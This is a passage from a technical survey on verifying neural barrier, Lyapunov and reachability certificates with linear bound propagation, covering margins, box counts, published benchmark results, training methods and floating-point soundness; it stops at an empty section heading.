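The barrier condition applies only where h ≥ 0, and that set usually has a curved boundary, while the verifier works on boxes. It could demand the derivative inequality on the whole domain, but Li and colleagues warn that this is likely to fail even for a valid certificate. They instead use the same either-or form as Vertovec and colleagues and prove that at every state of the domain

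h(x) < 0  or  ∇h · f + αh ≥ 0.

The verifier discards a box if either alternative holds throughout it, so a box wholly outside the safe set drops out at once.

For a Lyapunov function, the decrease condition only has to hold in the shell c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ around the equilibrium, so the verifier checks that at least one of three alternatives holds: V < c₁, V > c₂, or ∇V · f ≤ −κV. Any additional requirement, such as h being negative at the unsafe states, goes on the list as a separate task that the verifier must also clear.

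A box that crosses the boundary h = 0 contains states on both sides, so the first alternative doesn't apply. The derivative inequality must then hold on the whole box, including the part outside the safe set. If the inequality holds strictly on the boundary, it also holds a short way beyond it, so small enough boxes pass the check.

If the derivative condition holds only with equality at some state, splitting may never finish. In the running example, both h and the derivative x₂² are zero at the boundary state (√6, 0). A little further out along the x₁ axis, h is negative and the derivative is still zero, so the inequality fails. A little further in, h is positive. Any box with (√6, 0) in its interior contains both kinds of state, so the verifier can neither prove the inequality throughout the box nor show that h is negative throughout it. It keeps splitting around this point although h is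 a valid barrier function.

Changing the certificate solves the problem. With h = c − (1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²) and c > 0, the derivative of h along the same dynamics is x₁² + x₂², which is positive everywhere on the boundary.

### The edge of the domain

Even if h never becomes negative, a trajectory can leave the domain and reach states where the verifier has proved nothing. For example, h rises everywhere in the square from 0.5 to 1.5, but trajectories leave the square through the side x₁ = 1.5 because position increases there at a rate of at least 0.5.

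The barrier criterion in the tutorial assumes that the set h ≥ 0 lies inside the domain, so no trajectory can leave the domain without first leaving the set. Wang and colleagues satisfy this assumption by adding a border of inadmissible states where h has to be negative. For their pendulum, the admissible angular velocities are between −4 and 4, while the domain extends from −5 to 5.

For Lyapunov functions, Li and colleagues' earlier paper on training controllers allows the set V ≤ c₂ to reach the edge of the domain, but adds a check that the motion there points back inside. If the domain is a box, the velocity fᵢ must be negative on the face where xᵢ is at its upper limit and positive on the opposite face. The tutorial also allows fᵢ to be zero. The query again has two alternatives, so each state on a face must satisfy either V > c₂ or the sign condition on fᵢ. This check is much easier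 than the main condition because it involves no gradient and each of the 2n faces is a box with one dimension fewer. If the control has not been fixed, the same control must satisfy both the edge check and the derivative condition at any edge state where V ≤ c₂.

The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify has no such check. In their cart-pole problem, where a cart balances a pole, the domain limits the cart's velocity to [−3, 3]. The formula requires h to be negative only where the cart's position is outside [−2, 2]. It therefore allows h to be positive at a velocity of 3, where further acceleration would take the cart out of the domain. The proof would need either the edge check or a border like that of Wang and colleagues.

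### How the number of boxes grows

Suppose every side of a box has width w. Interval bounds have errors roughly proportional to w, while the errors of tangents and McCormick bounds shrink with w². Later operations only rescale these errors and add them up, so the total error of linear bounds is at most Cw² for some constant C that depends on the network and the dynamics. (The gradient of a ReLU network is an exception on boxes where it jumps.)

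Let m be the smallest margin by which the condition holds anywhere. A box is certain to pass once Cw² < m, so its width has to be about √(m/C). Covering a domain whose n sides have length D then takes about

Dⁿ (C/m)^(n/2)

boxes. With interval bounds, whose error is C′w, the number is about (C′D/m)ⁿ.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with dimension for both linear and interval bounds, but linear bounds halve the exponent on the margin. If the margin shrinks to a quarter, linear bounds need 2ⁿ times as many boxes and interval bounds need 4ⁿ times as many. In six dimensions, those factors are 64 and 4,096. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same advantage for bounds that use higher derivatives of the network. Each box takes slightly longer to check, but the tighter bounds rule out far more of the search space.

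A minimum box size limits the number of boxes, but that limit still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues start with boxes of half-width 0.2 and stop splitting once the half-width is at most 0.005. If each split halves one side, this takes six splits per coordinate. One starting box can then become 64² = 4,096 boxes for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and 64⁴, about 17 million, for their four-dimensional navigation task. When a box still fails at the minimum size, they add its centre to the training data, although some of these failures may be false alarms.

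The formula uses the worst margin everywhere, so it overestimates the work of a verifier that splits only where necessary. Its exponent also includes coordinates that may never need splitting, when it should count only those in which the bounds are too loose. In the running example, the verifier splits only x₂, so the number of boxes grows as it would for a one-dimensional system.

If the goal is only to show that trajectories can't leave a set, the derivative needs the right sign only in a thin shell along the boundary, which takes far fewer boxes to cover than the whole interior. Li and colleagues proved in this way that a planar quadrotor with six state variables stays in the set V ≤ 0.2, using a shell in which V varies by only 0.00001. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the state dimension n, because the boundary has n − 1 dimensions.

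### The margin problem

All these estimates assume that m is positive. For a value function from reachability, it is usually zero.

Take a car at distance d from a wall, approaching it at speed v. Its acceleration u can be anything between −1 and 1, so d changes at rate −v and v at rate u. The current safety margin is d. If v is positive, full braking stops the car after a further distance of v²/2, so the smallest distance it will ever have under the best control is

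h = d − v²/2.

The gradient is (1, −v), and the best rate of change is

max over u of (−v − vu) = −v + v = 0.

While the car brakes as hard as it can, the closest it will get to the wall doesn't change. Likewise, for any exact value function h, as long as the smallest margin lies in the future, the best control keeps h constant, so max ∇h · f is exactly zero.

The reachability literature states this as an equation. Wang and colleagues write the condition for the infinite-horizon function as

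0 = min{ l(x) − h(x), max over u of ∇h · f + γh },

where l is the current margin. The ordinary value function is the case γ = 0. At each state, at least one of the two entries must be zero, so wherever h is below l, the derivative condition holds with equality. The result of Choi and colleagues, max ∇h · f ≥ 0, is the weaker half of this statement. Solanki and colleagues likewise start from an equation for the finite-horizon function. Yang and colleagues name this as the difference between the two kinds of certificate: inequalities define barrier functions, while an equation defines a value function.

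A network that approximates h has small errors in both directions. Suppose training gives d − 0.495v², whose second coefficient is one percent too small. The best rate of change is now −v + 0.99v = −0.01v, which is negative whenever the car is approaching the wall. Smaller boxes bring the bounds closer to this negative number, so no amount of splitting can produce a proof. The failed proof reflects a real error in the learned function, which at a speed of 10 marks a distance of 49.6 as safe although the car needs 50 to stop.

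The term αh in the barrier condition helps only inside the set. For the learned function above, the condition fails in a strip along the boundary where αh is less than 0.01v. A larger α makes the strip thinner but has no effect on the boundary itself, where h is zero.

The largest safe set leaves no margin at boundary states that are not yet touching an obstacle. If some control could push the system strictly inward from such a state, it would also bring states slightly outside the set into it safely, so the set would not be the largest. A certificate therefore has to exclude some safe states to gain a margin. With d − 0.505v², the best rate of change is +0.01v, and the car has to keep a distance of 50.5 at a speed of 10.

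Yang and colleagues, who study discrete-time systems, found the expected failure in a similar problem, a mass with limited acceleration. After ordinary training, the learned safe region was larger than the true one and therefore invalid. Further training on counterexamples made it valid. But they warn that such training tends to shrink the region, and in some of their experiments it disappeared.

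Wang and colleagues build a margin into the training loss by subtracting a small constant λ from the derivative term. Where h is below l, training then pushes ∇h · f + γh toward λ, which is 0.05 in their experiments. They note that this makes the safe set smaller. A proof requires λ to exceed the fitting error of the derivative, and the difference between the two is the margin m that determines the number of boxes. With linear bounds, halving m multiplies the number of boxes by 2^(n/2), so reducing λ to enlarge the safe set makes the proof take longer.

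Solanki and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a different condition. They show that the network satisfies the reachability equation to within ε₂ everywhere, and its final condition to within ε₁. An error of at most ε₂ in the rate can add up to at most ε₂(T − t) over the remaining time, so the learned function differs from the true one by at most

ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Every state where the learned value exceeds ε is therefore safe until time T. To leave a margin between the network's actual errors and the limits in the condition, training continues until the largest sampled error stays below 95 percent of ε₂. Solanki and colleagues use dReal for the proof, but the proof needs bounds on a residual, which ∂-CROWN also computes, so branch-and-bound could replace the solver.

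This method becomes more conservative as the horizon grows. If ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.02, the designer has to exclude from the safe set all states with a value below 0.03 for a horizon of one second, and below 0.21 for ten seconds. For an infinite horizon, the method provides no guarantee. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) had already proposed correcting a DeepReach solution by a bound on its error, but the practical version of that bound is only probabilistic for general nonlinear systems.

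### Near an equilibrium

The Lyapunov conditions have no margin at the equilibrium. The dynamics f are zero there, so ∇V · f is zero, and V should be zero too.

When V is an exact quadratic and the system is linear, the margin at distance r from the equilibrium is proportional to r², while the error of linear bounds on a box of width w is proportional to w², so the boxes have to shrink in proportion to r. The ring between r and 2r takes about the same number of boxes whatever r is, so each halving of the unproved region's radius adds about the same number of boxes. The verifier can therefore get very close to the equilibrium with few extra boxes, but a box with the equilibrium in its interior will generally fail, however small it is.

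A learned V can also make the condition false at or near the equilibrium. Li and colleagues put a sigmoid at the end of their network, which keeps V strictly above zero. Since f = 0 at the equilibrium, the condition ∇V · f ≤ −κV becomes 0 ≤ −κV there, which is false. Replacing the right-hand side with zero doesn't remove the problem, because training rarely puts the minimum of V exactly at the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the dynamics are approximately Ax, where x is the displacement and A is a fixed matrix. If the gradient at the equilibrium is a small nonzero vector g, the derivative of V is therefore approximately g · Ax. This changes sign when x changes to −x, so unless it is zero for every x, V increases on one side of the equilibrium, even at states arbitrarily close to it.

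The shell c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ leaves out the states where V < c₁. Earlier methods cut out a small rectangle instead, which gives no information about what trajectories do inside it. Li and colleagues prove that both V ≤ c₁ and V ≤ c₂ are invariant within the domain, so a trajectory that reaches the inner set stays there. If the condition includes κ, the trajectory gets there within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. For c₁ = 0.01, c₂ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this bound is about 46 seconds.

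The excluded inner set can be very small. In the seven examples with a formal proof for the whole shell, Li and colleagues report values of c₁ between 0.0068 and 0.022. They estimate by sampling that the inner set filled 0.003 to 0.08 percent of the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

### Moving the thresholds during a run

The designer doesn't know in advance which c₁ and c₂ will work. Earlier methods found them by bisection, with a complete verification run for every candidate. Li and colleagues adjust both thresholds within a single run.

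After bounding a batch of boxes, the verifier picks the unproved box with the worst bound and searches it for a counterexample. If it finds one, it computes V at that state. If this value is closer to c₁ than to c₂, the verifier raises c₁ to slightly above the value. Otherwise, it lowers c₂ to slightly below the value. Either change puts the counterexample outside the shell between c₁ and c₂, and the run continues with the remaining boxes.

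Boxes proved earlier remain proved when the shell shrinks. The verifier has shown that every state in them is outside the old shell or satisfies the derivative inequality. The new shell lies inside the old one, so states outside the old shell are also outside the new one, and the inequality doesn't contain c₁ or c₂. The edge check also remains valid, because lowering c₂ only removes states from it. The shell can only shrink, because moving a threshold the other way would add states that the earlier proofs may not cover.

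This works well if the violations are close to the two thresholds, as they tend to be after training on counterexamples. A violation near the middle of the shell weakens the result more. If the shell runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and a counterexample has V = 0.4, the rule raises c₁ to just above 0.4. The resulting proof is sound, but it guarantees only that trajectories reach a much larger inner set. If the thresholds meet, the shell is empty and the verifier reports failure.

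The same trick needs a change for barrier functions. Shrinking the safe set from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ c means replacing h with h − c, and the condition becomes

∇h · f + αh ≥ αc.

The right-hand side was zero before, so the new condition is stricter, and a proof of the old condition may not prove the new one. But the verifier has already computed a lower bound on the left-hand side for every box. If it stores these bounds, it can keep each box whose bound is at least αc as verified and return only the others to the list.

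## What has been verified, at what size and at what cost

In the main published experiments on smooth networks, bound propagation has proved derivative conditions over whole regions in up to four dimensions. In six dimensions, the best result is a proof for a thin shell around one set. Run times range from under two seconds to more than two days, but they are hard to compare directly because the experiments differ in many ways.

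| Experiments | Certificate | State variables | Control | States to cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Barrier functions | 2 to 4 | None in four systems, free in two | Whole domain | All six proved |
| Li and colleagues | Lyapunov functions | 2 or 4 | Fixed neural controller | Almost the whole region of attraction | All seven proved |
| Li and colleagues | Lyapunov functions | 6 | Fixed neural controller | Thin shell around one set | Proved for one of three systems |
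| Zhang and colleagues | Barrier functions | 2, 3 or 6 | Free | Boxes along the boundary | At most 99.3 percent of the boxes |

### Barrier functions over a whole domain

Vertovec and colleagues tested tanh networks on six systems, four of which have no control input. The first of these four is the running example with x₁³/3 added to the acceleration and two obstacles, one round and one L-shaped. The second, Darboux, is a common test because methods based on linear matrix inequalities reportedly find no polynomial barrier function of degree below six for it. The third has exponential and trigonometric terms, and the fourth is a drone with three state variables that has to avoid an obstacle. The two systems with a control input are a simple two-dimensional system and the cart-pole, which has four state variables.

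All six proofs succeeded on a desktop computer with an Nvidia GTX 1060, a mid-range graphics card from 2016.

| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Time limit reached |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Time limit reached |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | No result given |
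| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result given |

The two rows without a dReal result are presumably the systems with a free control. If so, the three million regions belong to the cart-pole.

Dividing the time by the number of regions separates the effect of a larger network from the effect of more state variables. A region takes between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds with two layers of 64 neurons, and about 16 milliseconds with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The larger network has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers, so the time per region seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. This growth is mild enough that bound propagation can handle networks that dReal cannot.

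Adding state variables increases the computation much more because it multiplies the number of regions. Under the estimate of Dⁿ(C/m)^(n/2) boxes, the number of boxes is squared when the state goes from two dimensions to four and nothing else changes. The 4,608 regions of the smaller system with a free control would then become 21 million, seven times the number that the cart-pole needed. The two systems differ in many other ways, so closer agreement would be surprising.

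By the same rule, a comparable system with six state variables would need about five billion regions, or about six weeks on the same graphics card. This extrapolation from one benchmark is crude, but it suggests that six state variables are near the limit of what faster hardware could handle, and that eight would require more than a thousand times as much computation.

### Lyapunov functions in continuous time

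Li and colleagues trained neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions, then used alpha-beta-CROWN to verify the derivative condition. Because the controller is part of the certified system, the verifier has to bound it too, but doesn't have to search for a good control. For the first seven systems in the table, the proof excludes a small set around the equilibrium and extends almost to the edge of the region of attraction.

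| System | State variables | Time with alpha-beta-CROWN | Time with dReal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3.94 s | 39,265 s | 9,966 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 3.00 s | 359 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 3.64 s | 1,480 s | 406 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 3.94 s | 1,709 s | 434 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 3.77 s | 114 s | 30 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 3.67 s | 142 s | 39 |
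| Cart-pole | 4 | 76,443 s | No result | – |
| Planar quadrotor, thin shell only | 6 | 209,504 s | No result | – |

The paper puts the speed-up over dReal at 40 to 10,000 times, but the smallest ratio in its own figures is 30.

Verification took three to four seconds for each of the six two-dimensional systems, although dReal's times for them vary by a factor of 345. Fixed overhead, such as building the computation graph, probably accounts for much of the three to four seconds. Verifying the cart-pole took 21 hours, ten times as long as training its controller and certificate.

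That is also 36 times as long as the slowest proof by Vertovec and colleagues, which was presumably for a cart-pole too. But the two proofs cover very different sets of states. Vertovec and colleagues limit the pole to 30 degrees from upright, and their domain has a volume of about 121 (in metres, radians and seconds). In an example run, the domain of Li and colleagues has a volume of about 48,000. Most of it lies outside the region of attraction, where the proof only has to bound V, but the region itself still has a volume of about 300. The conditions also differ, because the Lyapunov condition has no term like αh to widen its margin inside the set.

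Li and colleagues trained certificates for three six-dimensional systems: a planar quadrotor, a ducted fan and PVTOL (a simplified model of an aircraft that takes off vertically). Only the quadrotor has a formal proof, and it covers only the thin shell around the set V ≤ 0.2. The proof took 58 hours and does not guarantee that trajectories converge to the equilibrium. For the larger shells of all three systems, the evidence is that a gradient-based search found no counterexample.

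The largest system is a quadrotor in three-dimensional space, with twelve state variables. More than a million sampled trajectories converged to the equilibrium, but longer searches often still found states where V does not fall. The derivative condition is false for networks with such states, so no verifier, however fast, could prove it without excluding those states.

Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty in higher dimensions mainly to loose bounds on the product of the gradient and the dynamics. Bounding this product also causes the trouble in the running example.

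### Barrier functions on boundary boxes

Zhang and colleagues tested LightCROWN only on boxes along the boundary of the safe set. The controls are not fixed in advance, and the verifier tries the corners of the control set for each box. The networks have a single hidden layer, with 6 neurons for a pendulum, 64 for a Dubins car and 8 for a planar quadrotor. The initial grid has 600 intervals per dimension for the pendulum, 50 for the car and 6 for the quadrotor, so each starting box for the quadrotor spans a sixth of the domain in every coordinate. All runs used a server processor without a graphics card.

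The table gives the share of boundary boxes with a proof. "Adversarial" training exposes the network to worst-case state disturbances found by gradient search.

| System | Training | CROWN baseline, α = 0 | LightCROWN, α = 0 | CROWN baseline, α = 0.5 | LightCROWN, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Ordinary | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| | Adversarial | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
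| Dubins car | Ordinary | 83.4% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| | Adversarial | 75.6% | 90.5% | 67.2% | 80.4% |
| Planar quadrotor | Ordinary | 48.8% | 71.2% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| | Adversarial | 37.5% | 92.8% | 13.6% | 44.7% |

None of these networks has been proved to be a barrier function, because even one unproved box could contain a way out of the safe set. The highest success rate in the tables is 99.3 percent, although the abstract has success rates improving "up to 100%".

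The columns for α = 0 matter most for safety, because αh is zero on the boundary. The boxes also contain states just outside the safe set, where a larger α makes the test stricter.

For the pendulum, the choice of verifier and the value of α make little difference. Under ordinary training, all the rates lie between 90.8 and 91.1 percent, including those of the second baseline, the interval method of Wang and colleagues. If loose bounds were the obstacle, tighter methods should give higher rates, so the remaining 9 percent are more likely to contain real violations, and better training removed most of them.

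LightCROWN's bounds help most on the quadrotor. With adversarial training and α = 0, LightCROWN verified 92.8 percent of the boxes in 903 seconds, compared with 37.5 percent in 1,503 seconds for the CROWN baseline. Verifying more boxes saves time because the program has fewer to split. Each split halves a box along every coordinate, so one failed box in six dimensions becomes 64 smaller ones.

The gap between LightCROWN and the baselines grows with network size. For a Dubins car network with 128 hidden neurons and α = 0.5, LightCROWN verified 78 percent of the boxes, while each baseline verified 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage in run time across network sizes.

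### How fair are the comparisons with dReal?

Vertovec and colleagues checked the same trained networks with dReal and their own method, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. The hardware was less equal, because linear bound propagation ran on a graphics card and dReal runs on the main processor. Neither set of published times includes dReal's tolerance δ, which affects how finely it has to search.

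dReal also splits the state space into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to rule them out. The speed-ups therefore mix the benefit of the graphics card with that of tighter, linear bounds. A more informative baseline would run interval bounds with the same splitting rule on the same card. Among verifiers built for certificates, differences in speed are much smaller. On the same processor, the interval method of Wang and colleagues took between 0.6 and 2.3 times as long as LightCROWN, although it often proved fewer boxes.

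Li and colleagues' verifier and dReal may not have been timed on the same task. The verifier adjusts the thresholds c₁ and c₂ as it runs. dReal needs fixed thresholds for each query, so finding them would take several queries. It is unclear from the paper whether dReal's times cover one query or the whole search.

For the runs where dReal timed out, only a minimum speed-up is known. Vertovec and colleagues don't state the time limit, but one successful dReal run took 1,820 seconds, so the limit for that run was at least that long. If the same limit applied to every run, linear bounds were at least 72 times faster than dReal on the third benchmark and at least 12 times faster on the large network.

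Hardware could explain much of a thirtyfold speed-up, such as the one for path tracking, but it is unlikely to explain the factors of 312 and 383 that Vertovec and colleagues measured with an old graphics card, let alone the factor of nearly 10,000 for the Van der Pol oscillator. The advantage of linear bounds on these networks is therefore real, but other users should not expect the same ratios. The advantage may disappear for very small networks. On a ReLU barrier with 20 neurons, dReal was slightly faster than a dedicated exact method.

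dReal has the practical advantage of needing no relaxations designed for the problem. The user writes down the formula, and the solver accepts any combination of the functions it supports. A bounding method needs a sound relaxation for every operation, and a mistake in one of them can produce a false proof.

### Value functions from reachability

None of the certificates above is a value function from reachability. The broadest set of tests for those is Cersyve-9, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from nine control tasks:

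| State variables | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | Double integrator, pendulum |
| 3 | Unicycle avoiding an obstacle |
| 4 | Lane keeping, quadrotor, cart-pole, point mass avoiding an obstacle |
| 5 | Robot dog |
| 6 | Robot arm with three joints |

The systems evolve in discrete time under a fixed controller. If x⁺ is the next state and l(x) the current safety margin, the verifier has to prove two implications for every state of the domain:

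if h(x) ≥ 0, then l(x) ≥ 0
if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x⁺) ≥ 0

The first condition keeps unsafe states out of the set h ≥ 0, and the second makes the set invariant from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues obtained verified networks for all nine tasks, but neither condition contains a gradient, so these results are not evidence that a verifier could prove a derivative condition for the same systems.

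They also chose not to verify the equation that defines the value function, because a trained network never satisfies it exactly. Verification therefore certifies the set h ≥ 0, but the network's value at a state inside the set need not be the smallest future margin. In this respect the network is closer to a discrete-time barrier function, even though its training started from the reachability equation.

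The proofs rely on mixed-integer linear programming, which requires the certificate, the dynamics and the controller to be piecewise linear. A ReLU network can approximate nonlinear dynamics. Yang and colleagues fitted a network directly to the robot dog's motion under its controller, so applying the proof to the robot requires a bound on the model error.

Yang and colleagues preferred mixed-integer programming to alpha-beta-CROWN because, they argue, advanced verifiers do worse on networks this small. Others can now test that claim, because *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes the nine tasks as a benchmark. The benchmark combines each task's certificate, dynamics and controller into a single network that any competing tool can read.

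The certified reachability method of Solanki and colleagues is closer to a derivative condition, because it works in continuous time and its residual contains the network's gradient. The method writes the trained network as a formula, and dReal searches for a time and state at which the error exceeds its limit. If dReal finds one, training continues with more weight on that part of the domain. This repeats until dReal proves that no such point exists. Each round requires a full run of dReal, which is slow.

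The Lyapunov functions of Li and colleagues offer a useful contrast. Their training also starts from a differential equation, due to the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. In the form they use, it reads

∇W · f = −a (1 + W)(1 − W) ‖x‖ᵖ

with a > 0 and the equilibrium at x = 0. The solution W is zero at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so it describes the largest possible region exactly, much as a value function describes the largest safe set.

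Zubov's equation has a built-in margin. Where W = 0.5, for example, W falls at a rate of 0.75a‖x‖ᵖ, so a trained network can violate the equation by almost that much and still satisfy the Lyapunov condition ∇W · f < 0. A reachability value function usually has no such margin, which may be a large part of why researchers have had more success verifying continuous-time Lyapunov functions.

### Training on counterexamples

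Training affects both whether a proof exists and how long it takes to find. The usual method is counterexample-guided training. After ordinary training, a program searches for states that violate the condition, adds them to the training data and trains the network further. It repeats this until the search finds no violations.

Li and colleagues tested the counterexample step on the cart-pole. When they left it out, every sampled trajectory converged, but a gradient search still found violations and no certificate passed formal verification. Every training run that used both this step and the earlier stage gave a provable certificate. Runs that skipped the earlier stage and started with counterexamples all failed, because violations accumulated faster than training could remove them. No run succeeded when the earlier stage used random samples instead of states carefully chosen from inside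 and outside the estimated region of attraction.

In the method of Yang and colleagues, the mixed-integer solver finds counterexamples slowly, one per run. They therefore start with a gradient search that handles many states at once, and run the solver only when this search has almost stopped finding violations. Most violations lie near the boundary of the safe set, where an ordinary gradient search tends to get stuck. Their search gradually changes direction until it moves along the boundary.

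Counterexamples can also shrink the safe set, since the easiest way to satisfy the condition at a counterexample is to classify it as unsafe. Earlier methods raised h at random states to counter this, which can pull truly unsafe states into the set. Yang and colleagues instead raise h only at states that satisfy the safety constraint and whose next state is already in the set. Adding such a state to a valid safe set keeps the set valid. During training the set is not yet valid, so the rule can still admit a wrong state, though less often.

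Wang and colleagues run the verifier during training and add the centre of each box that fails at the minimum size to the training data. This focuses training on the parts of the domain where the verifier cannot complete the proof, even if the search finds no actual violation there. However, training still evaluates the condition only at single states.

That can be inefficient, because training on counterexamples stops as soon as the condition is true, even if it is still hard to prove. The square in the running example contains no counterexample, but with equal mixing the verifier still has to split it.

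Adversarial training also requires the condition to hold under disturbances of the state, so it tends to leave a margin. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, its effect depended strongly on the verifier. For the quadrotor with α = 0.1, it raised LightCROWN's rate from 13.2 to 87.3 percent but the CROWN baseline's only from 13.2 to 29.4 percent. With α = 0, it lowered the baseline's rate. A margin at individual states therefore doesn't guarantee tighter bounds over a box.

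Yang and colleagues also shape the network to suit their solver, using a training penalty like SEEV's to reduce the number of linear pieces.

### Certified training

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds in the training loss. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Lyapunov functions for discrete-time systems. The training data are boxes that together cover the domain. For each box, linear bound propagation bounds the worst violation, and the loss is the amount by which this bound exceeds zero. The bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. In the running example, linear bounds with equal mixing gave −0.75, so this loss would be 0.75 on the whole square.

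A bound over the whole domain would be too loose to be useful, so the method also splits boxes during training. It starts with tens of thousands of boxes. After each epoch, it halves every box that still lacks a proof, along whichever coordinate gives the two halves the lowest total loss. For the planar quadrotor, the count grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. The loss also includes a small term for counterexamples found by gradient search and a term that keeps the region of attraction from collapsing, since a tiny region would satisfy the condition trivially.

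By the end of training, at least 94 percent of the boxes pass without further splitting. The verifier can start from these boxes instead of the whole domain. The table compares this method with an earlier counterexample-guided one on the same systems. In the eight-dimensional case, the controller must estimate the quadrotor's state from distance measurements, and the estimation errors count as additional state variables.

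| System | Training method | Training time | Verification time | Volume of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 state variables | Counterexamples | 8.4 min | 33 s | 239 |
| | Certified | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 | Counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 3.29 |
| | Certified | 1.5 h | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with estimated state, 8 | Counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
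| | Certified | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Much of the reduction in verification time comes from loading the boxes. Without them, the six-dimensional proof took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the eight-dimensional one did not finish in 12 hours. This moves some of the verification work into training. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the verified region was 16 times larger. For the eight-dimensional system, the total time fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger, though it still fills only about a thousandth of the domain.

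Shi and colleagues' proof for a six-dimensional quadrotor took 49 seconds and Li and colleagues' proof for a thin shell took 58 hours, but the problems are very different. Shi and colleagues' condition compares V at two successive states and needs no gradient. For both quadrotors, V is a quadratic function, not a network, and the controller has only eight neurons per hidden layer. The domain is also almost 800,000 times smaller. Because the condition is so simple, the verifier checked 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours for the eight-dimensional system, or nearly a million per second. Vertovec and colleagues' method handled about 1,400 regions per second on the hardest benchmark, with a larger network, a gradient to bound and an older graphics card.

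The same loss could use a bound on ∇h · f, since the gradient nodes and McCormick relaxations are also differentiable. Each training step would take longer because the graph is deeper. The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues already does this for continuous-time barrier functions, using zonotopes instead of linear bounds. With either kind of bound, the boxes must still cover the state space. Shi and colleagues expect that verification may fail when there are too many state variables, and they suggest splitting on the network's neurons as well as its inputs during training.

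## What a "verified" result guarantees

A verifier for a derivative condition returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A "falsified" result requires the least trust because it comes with a state that violates the condition, which anyone can confirm by evaluating ∇h · f + αh there. A "verified" result covers infinitely many states, so no single evaluation can confirm it.

An "unknown" result means only that the verifier ran out of time, so it doesn't show whether the function is valid. The barrier function in the running example is valid, but it gets this result on any domain with the boundary state (√6, 0) in its interior. An invalid function can also get it if the region where it violates the conditions is so small that the search misses it.

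### The model, the domain and the weights

A proof concerns the formula for f that the verifier received, so it applies to a real system only if it allows for model error. It covers only the states in the domain, and it guarantees a trajectory's safety only if the trajectory can't leave the domain.

The proof holds for one exact set of weights. Further training or conversion to a shorter number format creates a new function, which needs a new proof. Converting a weight to half precision, which saves memory on small processors, can change it by up to 0.05 percent, about 8,000 times the rounding error of single precision.

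*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that one network may exist as a training program, an exported file, a GPU computation and a mathematical object in a paper, and that ordinary mistakes can make these versions differ. For example, if training divided every speed by 10 and the exported file leaves out that step, the verifier proves a theorem about a different function than the one that was trained.

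### Rounding errors in the bounds

The theory behind the bounds uses real numbers, but a GPU calculates in floating point. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits) and rounds every result to the nearest number it can store, so 2²⁴ + 1 becomes 2²⁴. This means the order of operations can change the result, as when 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Rounding to the nearest number can push a computed lower bound above the true minimum. This happened earlier with the derivative of tanh, where the rounded chord 1 − 0.58z ended slightly above the curve. Directed rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the resulting range contains the exact value of a sum, whatever the order of the additions.

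Most network verifiers do not account for rounding, largely for speed. The standard GPU routines for matrix multiplication round to the nearest number, so directed rounding requires custom routines, which are usually slower. DeepPoly and DeepZ do account for rounding, and the developers of PyRAT say that it does too.

The rounding error in one bound is usually small. Adding n numbers in single precision gives an error of at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 64 numbers, this is about 0.000004 times that sum, and every layer of the network adds more error. The relative error grows when terms cancel, as they often do in ∇h · f, because the rounding error depends on the size of the terms, not their small sum.

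Errors don't add up from box to box, because the verifier bounds each box separately. But a single wrongly proved box invalidates the proof, and a large run has many boxes where this could happen. Suppose a run ends with 1.5 million proved boxes, their bounds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and each bound may be off by 10⁻⁶. About 15 of those bounds are then smaller than their possible error.

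If every bound is positive and none is off by more than e, the condition's value is still above −e everywhere, so any violation the verifier misses is smaller than e. But most verifiers don't compute e.

### How researchers have fooled verifiers

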